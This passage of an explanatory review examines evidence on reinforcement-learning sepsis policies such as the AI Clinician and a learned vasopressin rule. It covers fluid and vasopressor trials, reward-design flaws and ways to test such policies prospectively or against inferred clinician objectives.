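The physicians had information that the model lacked, because the written cases included findings from physical examinations and scans that the researchers took from discharge notes. This may be how physicians improved on poor recommendations, but the experiment did not vary the information, so its results cannot show how much the information helped. A top rating also does not mean that the patient would have lived. If all five experts shared a mistaken habit, physicians who had the same habit would have scored well.

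### Trials of less fluid and earlier vasopressors

On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Several trials have tested a shift in that direction, but none tested the AI Clinician's policy itself.

The largest such trial in early sepsis is CLOVERS, reported in *Early Restrictive or Liberal Fluid Management for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension* (Shapiro, Douglas and colleagues, 2023). At 60 American centres, it randomly assigned 1,563 patients whose blood pressure was still low after one to three litres of fluid. For the next 24 hours, one group received vasopressors first and fluid only as a rescue, and the other received fluid first and vasopressors only as a rescue. The restrictive group received a median of 1.3 litres of fluid and 59% of its patients received a vasopressor, compared with 3.4 litres and 37% in the liberal group. In the restrictive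 group 14.0% of patients died, compared with 14.9% in the liberal group, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4.4 percentage points fewer deaths with restriction to 2.6 points more. Enrolment stopped short of the planned 2,320 patients because a difference had become unlikely to emerge.

CLASSIC (2022) tested fluid restriction later in the illness, during what Critical Care Reviews calls the intensive care phase. About 42% of patients in each group died.

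Studies of past records have given much less consistent results. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* (Hamadtalla, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed two randomised trials and nine observational studies. Neither trial found that early vasopressors improved its main outcome. Four of the observational studies linked earlier vasopressors to fewer deaths, one linked them to more, and three found no association. All nine were open to confounding by indication, and each could adjust only for what its records contained.

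Randomisation removes that problem because treatment assignment does not depend on how the patient looks or what the family wants. Private information still affects who enters a trial, however. CLOVERS excluded patients with fluid overload. In ARISE FLUIDS, Peake and colleagues excluded patients with limits on their care and those their clinicians judged unsuitable. The trials therefore provide little evidence about the patients for whom clinicians had the strongest unrecorded reasons to choose one treatment over the other.

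### Why an average of zero leaves the question open

A personalised policy can help even if neither treatment is better on average. In this invented trial, half the patients are type A and half are type B.

| Invented example | Deaths with restricted fluid | Deaths with liberal fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 10% | 20% |
| Type B | 20% | 10% |
| All patients | 15% | 15% |

A policy that restricts fluid only for type A would lower deaths to 10%. One that confuses the two types would raise them to 20%. If the choice of strategy made no difference to any patient, every policy would leave deaths at 15%. The trial's averages would be the same in all three situations, so they cannot confirm or refute the policy.

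The AI Clinician's estimated score implied that deaths could fall from about 16% to 8% or lower. The CLOVERS fluid trial makes it unlikely that giving every patient less fluid and more vasopressor could reduce deaths by nearly that much, so most of the gain would have to come from matching treatments to patients.

Suppose that 15% of patients die under either strategy, and that a policy choosing between the two brings deaths down to 8%. At least seven patients in every 100 must then be people who would die with restricted fluid but live with liberal fluid. Because the averages are equal, at least another seven must be the reverse. The choice of strategy would decide whether at least 14 in 100 patients lived, and the policy would have to tell the two kinds apart. (This is only a rough guide, because the AI Clinician can change both doses every four hours, which is more flexible than a choice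 between two strategies.)

We might expect differences that large to show up in subgroups. Shapiro and colleagues found no clear effect among patients with heart failure, kidney failure or pneumonia, but the intervals were wide: for heart failure, restriction could have meant anything from 15 percentage points fewer deaths to 8 points more. Hamadtalla and colleagues report signs of benefit from early vasopressors in patients whose blood pressure falls very low between heartbeats. They recommend that future trials enrol patients by such features instead of by time alone.

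Researchers could use completed trials to test a learned policy. They could apply the policy to each CLOVERS patient's data at enrolment and note which strategy it would have chosen. About half the patients would have been randomly assigned that strategy, and researchers could compare their death rate with that of the other half. In the invented example, 10% would die in the first group and 20% in the second. Private information could not explain the difference, because patients were assigned to strategies at random.

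### From intensive care to the emergency department

CLOVERS and ARISE FLUIDS both tested treatment in the first hours of sepsis, and ARISE FLUIDS enrolled its patients in emergency departments. The AI Clinician was trained on data from patients already in intensive care, most of whom would have had some treatment before they arrived. A policy used in the emergency department would be applied earlier in the illness, when fewer test results are available.

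Treatment can also affect which patients appear in intensive care records. In CLOVERS, 67.3% of patients on restricted fluids went to intensive care within the first day, compared with 59.2% of those on liberal fluids. The researchers had assigned the strategies at random, so the strategy affected who was admitted, probably because hospitals usually give vasopressors in intensive care. Some patients in the restrictive group would have stayed on an ordinary ward if they had received more fluid. An analyst with only intensive care records would see these patients, who may have been less ill, among those given early vasopressors, but would not see similar patients treated with fluid. Early vasopressors could then look better than they are, even if the records described every admitted patient perfectly.

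Moving a policy between hospitals is a milder test, which the vasopressin study included. Kalimouttou and colleagues tested their Californian rule in three databases, where the share of patients who received vasopressin ranged from 20% to 47%. The rule recommended it for 87% to 89% of patients in all three. Because nearly everyone would get the drug, the rule mostly determines when to start it. After the researchers added features of the hospital and the intensive care unit to their analysis of the Pennsylvania data, the odds of death were 13% lower when care agreed with the rule. They call this consistent with their main result, but the confidence interval (0.75 to 1.01) just includes no effect.

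### Has anyone tried the vasopressin rule on patients?

Kalimouttou and colleagues did not test the rule on new patients. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that researchers plan to use the model in clinical settings and then expand it nationally, but describes no results.

A critique by Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, gives reasons for caution about the learned vasopressin rule. The original study compared the rule with weak alternatives, such as waiting until the norepinephrine dose passes 0.7 µg per kg per minute, although guidelines note that some clinicians add vasopressin at 0.25 to 0.5. The study also found a larger benefit than earlier trials would suggest. In pooled trials, the risk of death with vasopressin and similar drugs was 0.95 times the risk without them, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04.

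Murray and colleagues' most interesting objection is that many small rewards could add up to more than the penalty for dying. The reward function subtracted 20 points for a death and added one for each reduction in the norepinephrine dose. Discounting shrinks the penalty for later deaths. With γ at 0.99 per hour, a death at hour 120 subtracts only about 6 points when valued from the start, so dose reductions in each of the first seven hours would cancel it. The researchers who chose this reward surely did not think that seven dose reductions were worth a life, so even an objective that people write down themselves can imply preferences they do not hold.

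The VASSPR trial, described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025), addresses a closely related question by comparing two default thresholds for adding vasopressin. Its 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho switched thresholds every month. The lower threshold was a dose of other vasopressors equivalent to 0.1 µg of norepinephrine per kg per minute, and the higher was 0.4. Enrolment began in February 2024 and was due to end in July 2025. The expected sample of about 2,050 patients would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 33.0% to 27.6%.

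This design deals with the comfort-care problem that could affect the vasopressin study. A family considering withdrawal of treatment may influence whether a patient gets the drug, but not which strategy the hospital is using that month. Peltan and colleagues count every patient under the assigned strategy, whatever treatment clinicians then give.

VASSPR doesn't test the learned rule, which considers each patient's lactate, organ failure and time in shock as well as the norepinephrine dose. If the lower threshold saves lives, that would support the rule's general preference for starting early, but it would not show that the rule chooses when to start for each patient better than a fixed threshold does. If the two strategies are equal, a personalised rule could still help, for the same reason as in the fluid trials.

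Learned policies would be easier to test in diabetes, which Kalimouttou and colleagues mention as another use of reinforcement learning. A glucose reading can show within hours whether an insulin dose was too large, and staff can repeat it many times a day, whereas a sepsis policy trained on survival has only one outcome per patient. Frequent readings make it easier to tell whether a policy reaches its target, but they can't show that the target was the right one.

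### Prospective tests of the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician had not been tested prospectively in a clinical setting when *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* came out in 2023. A PubMed search in late 2026 found no such test, though one could have appeared elsewhere. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) examined the policy against four clinical hazards as a step towards using it, and several of the policy's original developers took part. The wider field is in a similar position. *From Protocols to Phenotypes* reports that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation, and *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes most of the evidence on AI-guided fluids as retrospective.

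A cautious next step would be to run the policy in shadow mode, where it makes recommendations for current patients but clinicians don't see them. This would show whether the data arrive in time and how often the recommendations are plainly unsafe. Staff could also ask clinicians the same day why their decisions differed from the policy's, which is impossible with records from 2012. Because nobody acts on the recommendations, shadow mode can't show whether they help patients.

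A randomised trial could show that, but it would measure the effect of offering advice to clinicians who are free to refuse it. In the 2023 study, advice raised full agreement with the policy by only about nine percentage points. If following the policy in every decision cut mortality by 5 points, and the benefit were proportional to the number of decisions changed, changing 9% of decisions would cut mortality by less than half a point. Starting from a death rate of 21%, a trial would need roughly 250,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. A disappointing trial could therefore mean that the policy is poor or that clinicians seldom followed it. Partial acceptance also complicates the analysis, because a clinician who chooses a plan next to the recommended one has neither fully followed the advice nor rejected it.

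### Benefit to patients and the right objective

None of these trials or advice experiments tested whether anyone had inferred clinicians' objectives correctly. Researchers chose the rewards for both the AI Clinician and the vasopressin rule, so neither policy contains an inferred objective to check. The fluid trials and VASSPR provide evidence on whether treatments help patients, while the expert ratings in the 2026 experiment provide evidence on whether physicians' choices match specialist opinion. The think-aloud study comes closest to providing evidence about clinicians' aims, because clinicians gave reasons as they decided, but the researchers did not compare those reasons with a reward inferred from the decisions.

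A policy can help patients even if the reward behind it misdescribes what clinicians want. If researchers wrongly infer that clinicians dislike giving fluid, the resulting policy will give less of it, which could save lives at a hospital where most patients are getting too much. Conversely, a reward that correctly includes the relief of suffering might produce a policy under which more patients die in hospital, because some of them wanted to stop treatment.

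Written cases could directly test whether an inverse method infers the right objective. Researchers could assign different physicians different goals, such as keeping a patient alive until relatives arrive, or avoiding a ventilator even at some risk to life. They would record only the physicians' treatment choices and see whether the method recovered each assigned goal. They could then repeat the analysis with the examination findings hidden from the algorithm. If the inferred objective penalized giving fluid only when those findings were hidden, the missing information would have caused the penalty. The test would need far more than six cases, and physicians following instructions may not behave as they do with their own patients, but researchers would know which goal each physician had been given.
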